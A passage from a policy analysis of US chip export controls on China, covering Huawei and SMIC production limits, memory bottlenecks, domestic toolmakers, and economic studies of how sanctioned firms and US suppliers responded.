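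Domestic competition can reduce the profit that equipment makers earn from higher sales. Hsiao (2026) found in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of China's ten listed makers of chipmaking equipment increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026. Most of them did not increase their gross margins, and the two largest jumps in profit came mainly from items unrelated to equipment sales.

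With enough volume, engineers can trace defects and raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Steady orders also attract new suppliers of machines, parts and materials, but those suppliers depend on suppliers of their own. Chinese toolmakers have record orders running into 2027, yet a shortage of components could delay deliveries (Li 2026, *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*).

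### Lithography and yield

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes its best chips with repeated exposures on DUV machines. Epoch AI puts SMIC's densest process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips reaches about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030, because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

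The extra exposures cause defects, which do more damage to large chips than to small ones. If defects fall evenly over the wafer, the yield is roughly

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die (a single piece of silicon). Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² AI chip would have a yield of only 12%.

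The formula probably explains why Huawei used smaller dies in its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950. The chip has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, down from about 665 mm² each in its predecessor, the 910C. SMIC's real yields are not public, but at the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the smaller die would roughly double the yield, from 18% to 35%. The smaller dies also leave two-fifths less silicon for arithmetic.

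Chinese companies held just 0.2% of the global lithography equipment market in 2025 (Dohmen and Feldgoise, *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, 2026). Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the main Chinese maker, says that more than 90% of the key components in its wafer-patterning machines are now domestic and that the machines are moving into volume production (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). The origin of the parts is little indication of how fine a pattern the machines can print. Scientists in Shenzhen have also reportedly built an EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines, but a foundry would still need many machines that run reliably all day.

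Huawei is also trying to get around the limits of its lithography by stacking two layers of older transistors, which it calls LogicFolding. It reports a 54% gain in density on a 2026 phone chip. The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding isn't due until 2030, and yield is again the main obstacle, since both layers have to work. If 70% of phone-sized dies work, about half the stacks would work, but with 800 mm² dies only one or two in a hundred would. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack much denser layers in 2028.

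### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits Huawei more than its processors do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and that only 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will instead use a slower kind of memory that China makes in quantity. The remaining 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.

The slower memory is a reasonable compromise for some work. When a model processes a user's question, it does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches, so slow memory matters less. When it generates the answer, it has to fetch its weights from memory repeatedly. Huawei therefore sells one version of the Ascend 950 with the slower memory for processing questions and keeps its scarce HBM for another version.

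CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. Even so, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output of compute would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI gets there by multiplying two gaps:

compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

For 2026 that is about 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200. For 2028 it is about 11 × 9, or 100. China's memory makers would have narrowed the first gap from 73 to 11, but Nvidia's better processors would have widened the second from 2.7 to 9. Even in an optimistic case for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese wafers going into HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would make only 12–18% of the compute that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

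### Software

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 but is far less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI thinks a shortage could help Huawei improve its CANN software and its next chip, because laboratories that can't buy Nvidia chips have to make Ascends work and would report the faults they find. It says this process has barely started. Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips slow it down, since a laboratory that has them doesn't have to debug Ascends itself. Leakage therefore weakens both a chip ban's immediate effect and its stimulus to Chinese industry.

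Good software would also let Huawei get more out of its strength in networking. The company plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 connected chips in late 2026, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. Distant chips in such a system share their links, so it performs well only if the software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

### Chip output in late 2026

Huawei doesn't publish its Ascend output, so the figures for 2025 are outside estimates. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports market share estimates from TrendForce, a Taiwanese research company. SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC's advanced chip capacity in 2025 is a forecast made before the year ended.

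| Measure | 2025 (estimated) | 2026 (projected) | Later (projected) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend chips made | 800,000 | 1.5 million | | Epoch AI |
| Share of China's AI server market: Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip suppliers | 46% | 56% | | Deng |
| Share of the same market: chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves | 20% | 23% | | Deng |
| Share of the same market: Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% | | Deng |
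| SMIC wafers a month at 7 nm and below | 45,000 (year-end) | 60,000 | 80,000 in 2027 | SemiAnalysis |
| CXMT wafers a month for HBM, at year-end | 5,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 in 2028 | Epoch AI |

TrendForce made its market forecast in June 2026. An earlier forecast had put the domestic share at 50% for the year. Huawei's Eric Xu has since said that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

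A rising market share is weak evidence of rising capability. Chinese companies' share of the domestic market also rises when foreign companies sell fewer chips there, and Beijing has discouraged purchases that Washington allows. A chip designed in China may also be made in a foreign foundry. Rhodium Group notes that the American rule of November 2026 tightened Chinese designers' access to these foundries. The best Ascend chip on sale is about half as fast at arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022.

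SMIC's accounts show that its factories ran at 97.3% of their capacity of 1.117 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026, 凤凰网 reports. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that Chinese customers provided 90.8% of its revenue. Most of SMIC's capacity has little to do with advanced AI chips. A twelve-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an eight-inch one, so the 60,000 advanced wafers that SemiAnalysis projected for 2026 would be about an eighth of that capacity.

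Analysts disagree about whether SMIC still holds Chinese AI chips back. SemiAnalysis expected it to have enough capacity for Huawei by the end of 2025, which would leave memory as the bottleneck. TrendForce says the shortage of advanced capacity at SMIC may constrain Cambricon, which reportedly wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that Cambricon has to compete with phone chips for the same production lines. SemiAnalysis and TrendForce could both be right if SMIC supplies Huawei first. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters and admitted that supply couldn't keep up with demand.

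### Chinese machines in Chinese factories

Estimates of the Chinese-made share of equipment in China's chip factories in 2025 range from about a fifth to over a third, because analysts measure it differently. Chinese companies supplied 21%, by value, of the wafer-processing equipment that Chinese factories bought that year, up from 10% in 2021, according to the research company MIR. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a Korean trade report, cites a Chinese research firm that found a similar share, 23%, for all equipment bought. The firm also found that Chinese machines made up 35% of those installed, up from 25% a year earlier. The installed share is higher because factories still spend most of their money on expensive foreign machines.

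The jump from 25% to 35% in one year is suspicious if it covers every machine in the factories. If the total number of machines grew by a fifth, about 85% of the new ones must have been Chinese. The figure more likely covers only machines installed during the year.

China's official target of 30% for 2025, set in the government's 2015 roadmap, was for equipment that makes 20–14 nm chips, according to CSIS's Allen. The 35% figure covers chipmaking equipment of every kind, so it doesn't prove that China beat the target, although CSIS's localization study treats it as proof. The same study says that the recent gains probably come from older processes.

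Progress also varies widely between types of machine. In etching, which cuts the pattern into the wafer, Chinese machines' share of domestic purchases rose from 10% in 2021 to 37% in 2025, according to MIR. A factory can therefore use mostly Chinese machines, for the easier steps, and still be unable to run without a few foreign ones. Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that YMTC aims for 70% domestic equipment but still depends on foreign machines for its most advanced memory.

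Foreign toolmakers' sales to China are mixed evidence of the same change. The five largest Japanese toolmakers sold 12% less to China in the year to March 2026, their first fall, although the Chinese market was flat in 2025. The big American toolmakers, limited to selling less advanced machines, were still increasing their sales.

### Stockpiles of foreign chips, memory and machines

Many Chinese AI chips of 2024 and 2025 contained foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7 nm wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, puts Huawei's stock at over 2.9 million TSMC dies, enough for at most 1.45 million 910C chips. Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, just before the American ban on them took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign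 HBM in 2026, so Huawei's output in 2027 should show much more clearly what Chinese suppliers can do.

The stock of foreign machines is harder to estimate. According to CSIS, the heads of ASML and ASM, two Dutch equipment makers, told investors in July 2024 that Chinese customers would soon buy less because they had to "digest" what they already had. Many machines were probably still waiting to be installed. Stockpiled machines still need spare parts and servicing, and buying foreign machines to stockpile takes sales away from Chinese toolmakers.

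### Did the controls speed this up?

People who think the controls backfired can accept that China already had plans of its own. CSIS's localization study estimates that Beijing had put $150 billion of public money into the industry, yet China still met only about 30% of its chip demand from domestic production in 2025, against a target of 70%. The spending had built factories without making customers want their products. Chinese toolmakers had only 10–15% of their home market before the controls. The controls then frightened customers into buying from Chinese suppliers, which brought demand into line with what those suppliers were planning to make.

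The change may also be permanent. Once a factory has tested a Chinese machine and adjusted its process to it, switching back to an American one costs money, and the same is true of a laboratory that has rewritten its software for Ascend chips. American companies could then lose these customers for good, even if the ban lasted only a few years. On this argument, Washington gave Chinese suppliers the customers that Chinese planners had failed to win for them with money.

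CSIS's Allen replies that China was already committed to replacing foreign technology. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and the 2015 roadmap set deadlines for domestic versions of a series of lithography machines, ending with EUV before 2030. Naura, a leading toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state money in 2021, before the broad controls. Research spending by the eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

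Allen also points to solar cells and electric vehicles. The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. In electric vehicles, Tesla trained its Chinese competitors. Its Shanghai factory came to buy more than 95% of its parts locally, its suppliers went on to sell to Chinese carmakers, and most of its early Chinese employees reportedly now work for those carmakers. Foreign toolmakers had similarly been teaching Chinese chip factories by helping them plan plants, fix machines and sometimes develop new processes. The 2022 controls stopped much of that help for advanced chips.

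Both industries show that China can advance quickly without controls to provoke it. Controls could still make a difference in chips, where the technology is far harder and customers had good reasons to prefer the foreign product. Allen accepts that the controls strengthened China's wish for self-reliance, but he treats its ability to achieve it as a separate question. He argues that the controls of 2018–2020 left foreign help available, while those of 2022 and 2023 took much of it away.

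Allen's comparison with nuclear submarines is less convincing. He says that if America offered to sell China its submarines, Beijing would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. That is surely true of a navy, but private companies buy most AI chips, and the backfire argument explains why they were reluctant for so long to buy Chinese ones.

The timing of the equipment figures somewhat supports the backfire argument. Allen puts Chinese suppliers' share of equipment sales in China at 9.6% in 2023, though he cites another estimate of 15%. By 2025 it was 21–23%, so most of the growth came after the broad controls. Part of that growth may be a rebound, because Chinese factories hoarded foreign machines in 2023 and 2024. A worldwide equipment shortage has since also pushed more of them towards local suppliers.

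The controls very probably made Chinese customers switch to domestic chips sooner. There is much less evidence that they brought forward the date when China can match Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI thinks the controls have made Huawei's progress harder, slower and more expensive, and expects its chips to remain three to four years behind through 2030. China can become both more self-reliant and less capable if its companies buy more domestic chips and those chips are worse than the ones they would have imported.

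### Why banning chips differs from banning machines

A ban on chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers, and a ban on machines limits how much they can make for them. In any year their sales are roughly

domestic sales = the smaller of (demand for domestic chips, domestic capacity)

In 2018, demand limited sales of advanced Chinese chips, because most buyers preferred foreign ones. A chip ban under those conditions directly increases domestic sales. In late 2026, capacity is the limit, since Huawei sells everything it can make. Tightening the ban now would do little for Huawei's immediate sales, and allowing more Nvidia chips into China would take few customers away from it. But Huawei can still charge more when Nvidia is absent, and investors are more willing to pay for a factory that will open in 2029 if they expect the ban to last.

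A ban on chipmaking machines creates a similar problem, because it gives Chinese toolmakers a protected market. Washington can limit what they make by withholding components and expert help, as it has done since 2022, but this creates customers for Chinese component makers. Each restriction slows the industries that need the restricted product, but also encourages substitution. Restrictions are therefore most useful where substitution is hardest, which for now means lithography.

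Suppose a rival makes 10 units of chips a year and wants 100. With foreign chipmaking machines, its output doubles every year; without them, it grows by a quarter a year. If a government bans chips and machines together, the rival makes about 30 units in the fifth year. If the machine ban comes three years after the chip ban, it makes 125, more than it originally wanted. These numbers are invented, but they show why banning chips well before machines is the worst order for the government. Between the two bans, the rival has a strong reason to build factories and can still buy the equipment.

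Banning machines first avoids this, but it leaves the rival free to train AI models on imported chips for several more years. A government that cares most about the next two or three years will not accept that, so it has to impose both bans at once. If it later wants to relax them, relaxing the chip ban first is easier to undo, because it can stop selling chips again but can't take back a machine that is already running in a factory.

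The American sequence was better than restricting chips first, but it had gaps. Washington persuaded the Dutch government to stop an EUV sale to SMIC in 2019, and banned both AI chips and many chipmaking machines on the same day in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands followed only in 2023, and Washington did not ban HBM until December 2024, more than two years after it banned the processors that need it. American officials also said they would update the rules every year, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to stock up. Allen concludes that such half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of a strict policy, including Chinese investment in substitutes, and comparatively few of its benefits.

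## What studies of Chinese and American firms have found

Whether a ban speeds up a rival's industry depends partly on what companies do after they lose a foreign supplier. Economists can study this with customs records, company accounts and patents, because the United States restricted exports to Chinese companies long before it banned advanced chips. Most of the studies use difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed at companies affected by a rule and subtract the change at similar companies that were not. They assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

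### The 2007 rule on military uses

In June 2007, BIS issued the China Military Catch-All Rule, which covered a list of "dual-use" products, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. American exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a listed product was intended for military use in China. They had to investigate their customers or risk fines and prosecution, so many stopped selling to any Chinese company whose military connections they couldn't judge.

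BIS's July 2006 draft of the rule covered 77 product categories. After public comments, BIS reviewed each category's military value, how much of it American companies exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere, then dropped 18. Chinese companies that had imported the dropped products gave economists an unusually good comparison group. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 remaining products before 2007 with companies that had imported some of the 18 dropped ones and none of the 59. Their data cover about 10,000 companies from 2000 to 2013.

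The rule cut the affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States by 89.5% compared with the other group. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, and they didn't buy noticeably more from other countries to make up the loss. They also did more research over the same period.

| Outcome at affected importers | Companies with any, before 2007 | Change in that share | Change in amount |
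|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |
| Patents related to controlled products | 2% | +1.1 points | +65.1% |
| Other patents | 12% | +2.9 points | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patents | 14% | +2.3 points | +30.4% |

The percentages in the last column look large partly because only about one company in eight applied for a patent in a given year before the rule. Liu and colleagues also calculated them with a variant of the logarithm that allows zeros. When most companies report zero, percentages calculated this way depend partly on the unit of measurement, so the changes in share are more reliable.

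Companies patented more in other fields as well as in the field of the controlled product, so they were not only trying to copy it. Some may have redesigned their own products to avoid needing it, or moved into other lines of business. Private companies account for most of the measured response, though the sample has too few state-owned companies to rule out an effect among them. Companies that already had patents increased their patenting more than those that had none, perhaps because a company has to learn how to patent.

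Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled products, those that sold to affected importers increased their patent applications related to the products by 361%, the largest figure in the study. This was about 0.07 extra applications per supplier per year, or roughly 90 a year across all 1,321 suppliers in the group. Neither their total patenting nor their R&D spending rose by a statistically significant amount.

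The supplier result may also be exaggerated. Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices, which were available only from 2014, and assumed that the same companies had been suppliers all along. A company that won its customers after 2007 by inventing a substitute would therefore count as an existing supplier.

For the importers, the patent results hold up better than the R&D result. When the researchers matched each affected company with an unaffected one of similar size, growth and research record, the effects on all the patent measures remained significant, but the effect on R&D spending did not. Another version of the method, which needs complete data for every year, gave similar estimates, but several were no longer significant, probably because the sample was much smaller. The researchers also checked whether companies were just filing patents on foreign inventions. Two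 facts count against this: Chinese law doesn't allow a patent on technology already known abroad, and the number of patents that examiners granted also rose.

A harder problem is that BIS did not drop the 18 products at random. It presumably kept those that mattered most to the Chinese armed forces, which Beijing probably cared more about too. Subsidies under China's 2006 self-sufficiency plan could have raised patenting in the same fields even without the American restrictions. The two groups' patenting had moved together until 2007, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the effect of a Chinese policy that began to work at the same time as the restrictions.

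Even if the rule caused all of the extra research, it did not make the companies more successful within the period studied. Relative to the comparison group, their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%, with no significant change in profits. A patent application shows that someone worked on a problem, but a factory may still be unable to make the product at a price customers will pay. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation lasted and whether it made companies more productive.

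### Companies on the Entity List

A company on the Entity List loses far more than one that can't import a few products, because BIS usually refuses the licences its suppliers need and foreign partners may avoid it altogether.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025), a study written mostly by World Bank economists, used an international patent database to compare 182 Chinese companies on the list with unlisted companies in the same industries that had similar patent histories. After listing, the companies applied for 9.9% fewer patents than the comparison group. The fall was 14.0% when the researchers gave more weight to frequently cited patents.

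The main cause appears to be the loss of American collaborators. Inventors in the United States contributed to about a third of the Chinese patents granted through the American, European and international systems between 2002 and 2012. After listing, companies that had worked with Americans did so less and patented less, while listed companies without American partners patented more. Companies with the largest patent portfolios in their industry also had smaller declines in patenting.

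Part of the apparent fall in patent quality may only be a change in where companies file patents. Cao and colleagues measured quality from filings at the American, European and international patent offices. A company that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to file there, even if its engineers are as inventive as before. The study also follows most companies for only a few years, because it covers listings between 2013 and 2019 and patents up to 2021. Cao and colleagues suggest that the long-run damage may be small as China's research capacity grows.

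Listing had a much larger effect on business. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses company accounts from 2012 to 2024. The three economists work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government. They estimate that listing reduced a company's revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. Revenue was down 35% after one year and 82% after five. The five-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020, so some of the difference may reflect which companies BIS chose first.

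A rule that restricts what a company can buy might reduce its sales this much for several reasons. Without American parts, the company may make worse products or too few of them, or customers may see it as a risky supplier. Albertson and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, but they found that companies cut staff more slowly than sales fell, which suggests that many expected to recover.

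They also found no significant change in solvency, and concluded that listing makes companies smaller but doesn't, on average, force them out of business. The evidence for this second point is weak, because only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had enough data. Each firm needed at least three years of accounts after listing, so a company that collapsed within two years could not be in the sample. On the other hand, a listed company might move its business into a new company with a different name. The old company's accounts would then show a collapse in revenue even though the business had continued.

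### More patents of lower quality

*Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) also examines the Entity List but finds that it increased patenting. The study covers 2,891 manufacturers traded on China's stock exchanges from 2015 to 2023. After BIS put a company, its parent or its subsidiary on the list, the company's invention patent applications rose by about 28% relative to other manufacturers. The share of applications that examiners granted within 18 months fell by 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points, from an average of about 9%.

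If the affected companies started at that average, the number of quickly granted patents fell by about a quarter while total applications rose by 28%. In that case, extra weak applications explain only part of the result, because the number of good ones also fell.

Quick approval is a doubtful measure of quality, though. Since 2017, companies have been able to request faster examination, and Chinese patent offices give priority to industries the government considers strategic. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* finds that the decline was mainly in technologies industrial policy does not favour. Lower quality could explain that pattern, but so could examiners moving favoured applications to the front of the queue. The study itself describes the measure as short-term and one-dimensional.

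Patent counts in China have a similar problem, because local governments long subsidized applications and companies can file patents to please officials. Companies on the Entity List have a particular reason to do this, since they may need state help to replace their American suppliers. Some of the 28% could therefore reflect patents filed to win government support rather than new technology.

### Suppliers gain while customers lose

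Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, measured how far Chinese and American research had separated. They compared how often each country's patents cited the other country's patents with how often they cited domestic ones. The two countries would be completely decoupled if neither cited the other, and completely integrated if inventors cited foreign patents as often as domestic ones.

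By this measure, the two countries became steadily more integrated between 2000 and 2021. China's dependence on American technology peaked around 2009 and then declined. Chinese companies in more decoupled sectors produced more patents but had lower profits, productivity and market values. Han and colleagues call this "reinventing the wheel", since the companies spent money developing things that already existed abroad. The sectors differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about cause and effect than the studies of particular rules.

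Han and colleagues looked separately at how American sanctions affected companies upstream and downstream of the targets. Upstream companies work on technologies that the sanctioned fields use, and downstream companies use what the sanctioned fields produce. Profits and innovation fell among sanctioned companies and those downstream of them. Upstream companies became more productive and did more original research.

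Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in patent numbers, although the upstream gain was modest. They also found that unlisted companies in the same field as a listed one patented less. The two studies are not fully independent, because they trace the links through patent citations in much the same way. But the study of the 2007 rule, which used invoices and examined a different rule, also found that suppliers did more research on the restricted products.

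The most useful finding for chips is probably that a ban hurts the company that loses its imports but creates an opening for Chinese companies that might supply replacements. Chinese toolmakers have gained this way, while the factories that buy their machines have lost access to better ones.

### China's rare-earth restrictions of 2010

In 2010, China itself cut the amount of rare earths that its companies could export. It dominated the production of these metals, which are used in magnets, electronics and many other goods. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied how industries in other countries responded.

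After China restricted supplies of rare earths, industries that depended more on them produced more related innovations than less exposed industries did, and also increased their exports. Much of the innovation let manufacturers use less of the metals. In the economists' model of world trade, this adjustment cancelled out the losses from the restrictions.

The rare-earth case shows that this response is not unique to China or its industrial policy, but it is an imperfect guide to chips. Companies outside China could keep buying rare earths at a higher price, and many of them were already among the world's best at designing motors and electronics. They also found it easier to use less of the metals than to stop depending on China for them. In 2025, Beijing could still put pressure on Washington by withholding licences for rare-earth exports. Innovation can therefore reduce the harm from a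 restriction without ending dependence on the supplier.

### Which results really conflict

| Study | What companies lost | Period of data | Effect on patents | Effect on business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Certain American dual-use products | 2000–2013 | Up 41.3% | Sales down 3.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | Most American goods and technology | 2006–2021 | Down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality | Not measured |
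| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | Most American goods and technology | 2015–2023 | Up about 28%, with fewer quick grants | Not measured |
| Albertson and colleagues | Most American goods and technology | 2012–2024 | Not measured | Revenue down 58% |
| Han and colleagues | Links with American technology, or access to it under sanctions | 2000–2021 | Up in decoupled sectors, down at sanctioned companies | Lower profits |

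The rise in patents after the 2007 rule is compatible with the fall that Cao and colleagues found after Entity List designations. An importer that lost one American component in 2007 could still hire American consultants, work with American inventors and buy everything else it needed for research. A company on the Entity List could do much less of this. Sales fell by 3.4% after the 2007 rule and by 58% after Entity List designations, which gives a rough idea of how much harsher the second measure was. A moderate restriction may give a company a reason to do research without taking away the means, but two studies are too few to establish a general rule.

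The two patent studies of the Entity List are harder to reconcile because they find opposite effects from the same measure, though they cover different companies. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* includes affiliates of listed companies, such as 14 stock-market subsidiaries of the state aircraft maker AVIC, and some of these may have bought few restricted goods. It also covers later listings, made when Beijing was giving more help to sanctioned companies. Even in the World Bank economists' data, companies without American partners patented more after listing, so a sample with more of them could show an overall rise.

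These differences might explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested this by applying both methods to the same companies. Albertson and colleagues cite several other papers that find more patenting or research after listing, so more studies support an increase than contradict it. The two studies agree that quality fell. Both measures of quality could mislead, but they have different faults, which makes the shared result somewhat more credible.

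The studies also differ, to a lesser extent, on profits. Han and colleagues found that sanctioned companies became less profitable, while Albertson and colleagues found no significant change. The requirement for three years of accounts after listing may explain the difference, since it excludes the companies that did worst.

### Why frontier chips are different

None of these estimates applies directly to advanced chips. The 2007 rule covered 59 product categories, many of them ordinary industrial goods for which a competent company could hope to make a substitute within a few years. To replace Nvidia's best chip, China also has to replace the foreign machines, materials and software used to make it. SMIC and its suppliers could raise their research spending by 49% and still be unable to print finer patterns.

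The studies also compare affected Chinese companies with unaffected ones. The October 2022 controls applied to the whole country, so they left no comparison group of Chinese AI companies that could still freely import the best chips. Researchers can compare Chinese companies with foreign ones, or companies that need many chips with companies that need few, but these groups differ in too many other ways.

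Comparing affected with unaffected companies also leaves out any effect that both groups share equally. If Beijing responds to an American rule by subsidising the whole industry, both groups do more research, and the comparison does not capture the shared increase. Industry-wide responses of this kind may be the most important ones in chips.

A large loss for one company can be a small loss for the country. If a listed maker of surveillance cameras loses half its sales to an unlisted Chinese competitor, the company is badly hurt, but China makes as many cameras as before. Albertson and colleagues measure what happened to the listed companies. That is what BIS needs to know if it wants to hurt those companies, but it is much weaker evidence about Chinese capability.

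Averages are also a poor guide because China's progress in AI chips depends on perhaps half a dozen large organisations, including Huawei, SMIC and CXMT. If one of them succeeds, it matters little that the average listed company shrinks. The companies in that study were much smaller, with an average revenue of about 700 million yuan and about 640 employees before BIS listed them. Huawei recovered from a listing that would have ruined most companies, with state support and research budgets that few others could match.

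The studies are also too short to show long-run effects, since the longest follows companies for about six years after a rule. The studies are best at showing how companies respond at first. Companies tend to do more research where they still can, and new business tends to go to domestic suppliers. How much progress companies make this way depends on how difficult the technology is.

### Costs to American companies

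Restrictions also take customers away from American companies, which could weaken the research that keeps them ahead. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, found that American suppliers stopped selling to restricted Chinese customers, as Washington intended, but struggled to find new buyers at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing fell.

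CSIS's *Collateral Damage* attributes the whole $130 billion loss to the October 2022 announcement and says the affected chip companies' shares fell by 2.5% afterward. That attribution can't be right, because the companies would have had to be worth $5.2 trillion, far more than all American chip companies at the time. The New York Fed study covers export controls across many industries since the 1990s, so the figure is better read as a total for many announcements.

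A loss of market value reflects what investors expected in the days around an announcement, not a loss of research, and investors can be wrong. An index of 30 large chip companies fell by 8% after the October 2022 controls and later recovered. According to CSIS, the New York Fed study found that the affected suppliers' capital spending stayed stable.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined R&D spending and patent filings at the 30 companies in that index, which come from the United States and allied countries. It used the companies' calls with investors to identify which ones the controls had affected, then compared the two years before each measure with the two years after. After Huawei's listing in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both raised R&D spending by about 30%, while patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others.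 After the 2022 controls, affected companies raised R&D spending by 68% and the others by 27%. Patent figures for this later period were not yet available.

The AI boom almost certainly explains this 41-percentage-point difference in research spending, though a literal difference-in-differences reading would attribute it to the loss of Chinese customers. The controls covered chips and machines for AI data centres, so the affected companies were the ones whose other customers were buying the most. CSIS gives this explanation itself. It also chose the companies from the September 2024 index, which leaves out any that had done badly enough to drop out by then.

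The study shows that the affected companies greatly increased their research despite the controls. It can't show whether they would have spent even more with full access to China. It also doesn't show what would happen in a slump, when a company that had lost its Chinese customers would have fewer others to rely on.

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* gives a much more pessimistic estimate, but for a much more severe policy. ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank that wants to keep chip controls to a minimum. Its model assumes that American companies lose all their chip sales to China, which came to about $77 billion in 2024, or 24% of their revenue. They put 17.7% of revenue into R&D, so

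lost R&D = $77 billion × 0.177 ≈ $14 billion a year.

If American chip companies lost only a tenth of their Chinese sales, which ITIF treats as the effect of Entity List restrictions, the same calculation gives about $1.4 billion. These companies spent $56 billion on R&D in 2024.

The calculation assumes that companies find no other buyers and that they cut research in proportion to lost sales. Both assumptions are reasonable for a maker of ordinary chips with spare capacity, but much less so for Nvidia during the AI boom, when other customers were waiting for the same chips. The CSIS figures also show that research spending can grow quickly at companies that have lost Chinese sales.

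Other evidence suggests that decoupling hurts American companies less than Chinese ones. Han and colleagues found that it had little effect on American companies. SCCEI's *How Does “Decoupling” Affect Firm Performance and Innovation*, a Stanford University summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that American companies' market values fell, but only half as much as Chinese companies'.

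CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed study, accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales and profits. It argues that these companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more, and that the worst outcome is for other countries' companies to take the Chinese orders.

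## What earlier technology embargoes did over decades

Older embargoes lasted for decades, so they can reveal effects too slow to appear in the studies of Chinese companies. The causes of those effects are harder to identify, because no one can observe how the Soviet Union would have developed if it had been able to buy American computers freely.

### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, ran the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc from January 1950 to March 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They had signed no treaty, and the committee could not punish anyone. Diplomats and technical specialists met in Paris to agree on what to restrict. Their decisions had to be unanimous, and each government then applied them under its own laws.

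The members kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods that might have military uses, such as computers and jet engines. They argued mostly about the industrial list. It banned some goods, limited the quantity of others, and allowed sales of still others if the seller's government kept track of how the buyer used them. A company that wanted to sell a banned item could ask its government to request an exception, which any other member could block.

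American aid at first kept Western European countries in the embargo against the communist bloc. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a chapter of a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Under American law, countries that sold restricted goods to the bloc could lose their aid, but Washington never cut off aid on those grounds, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

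### Soviet computing and the copying of IBM

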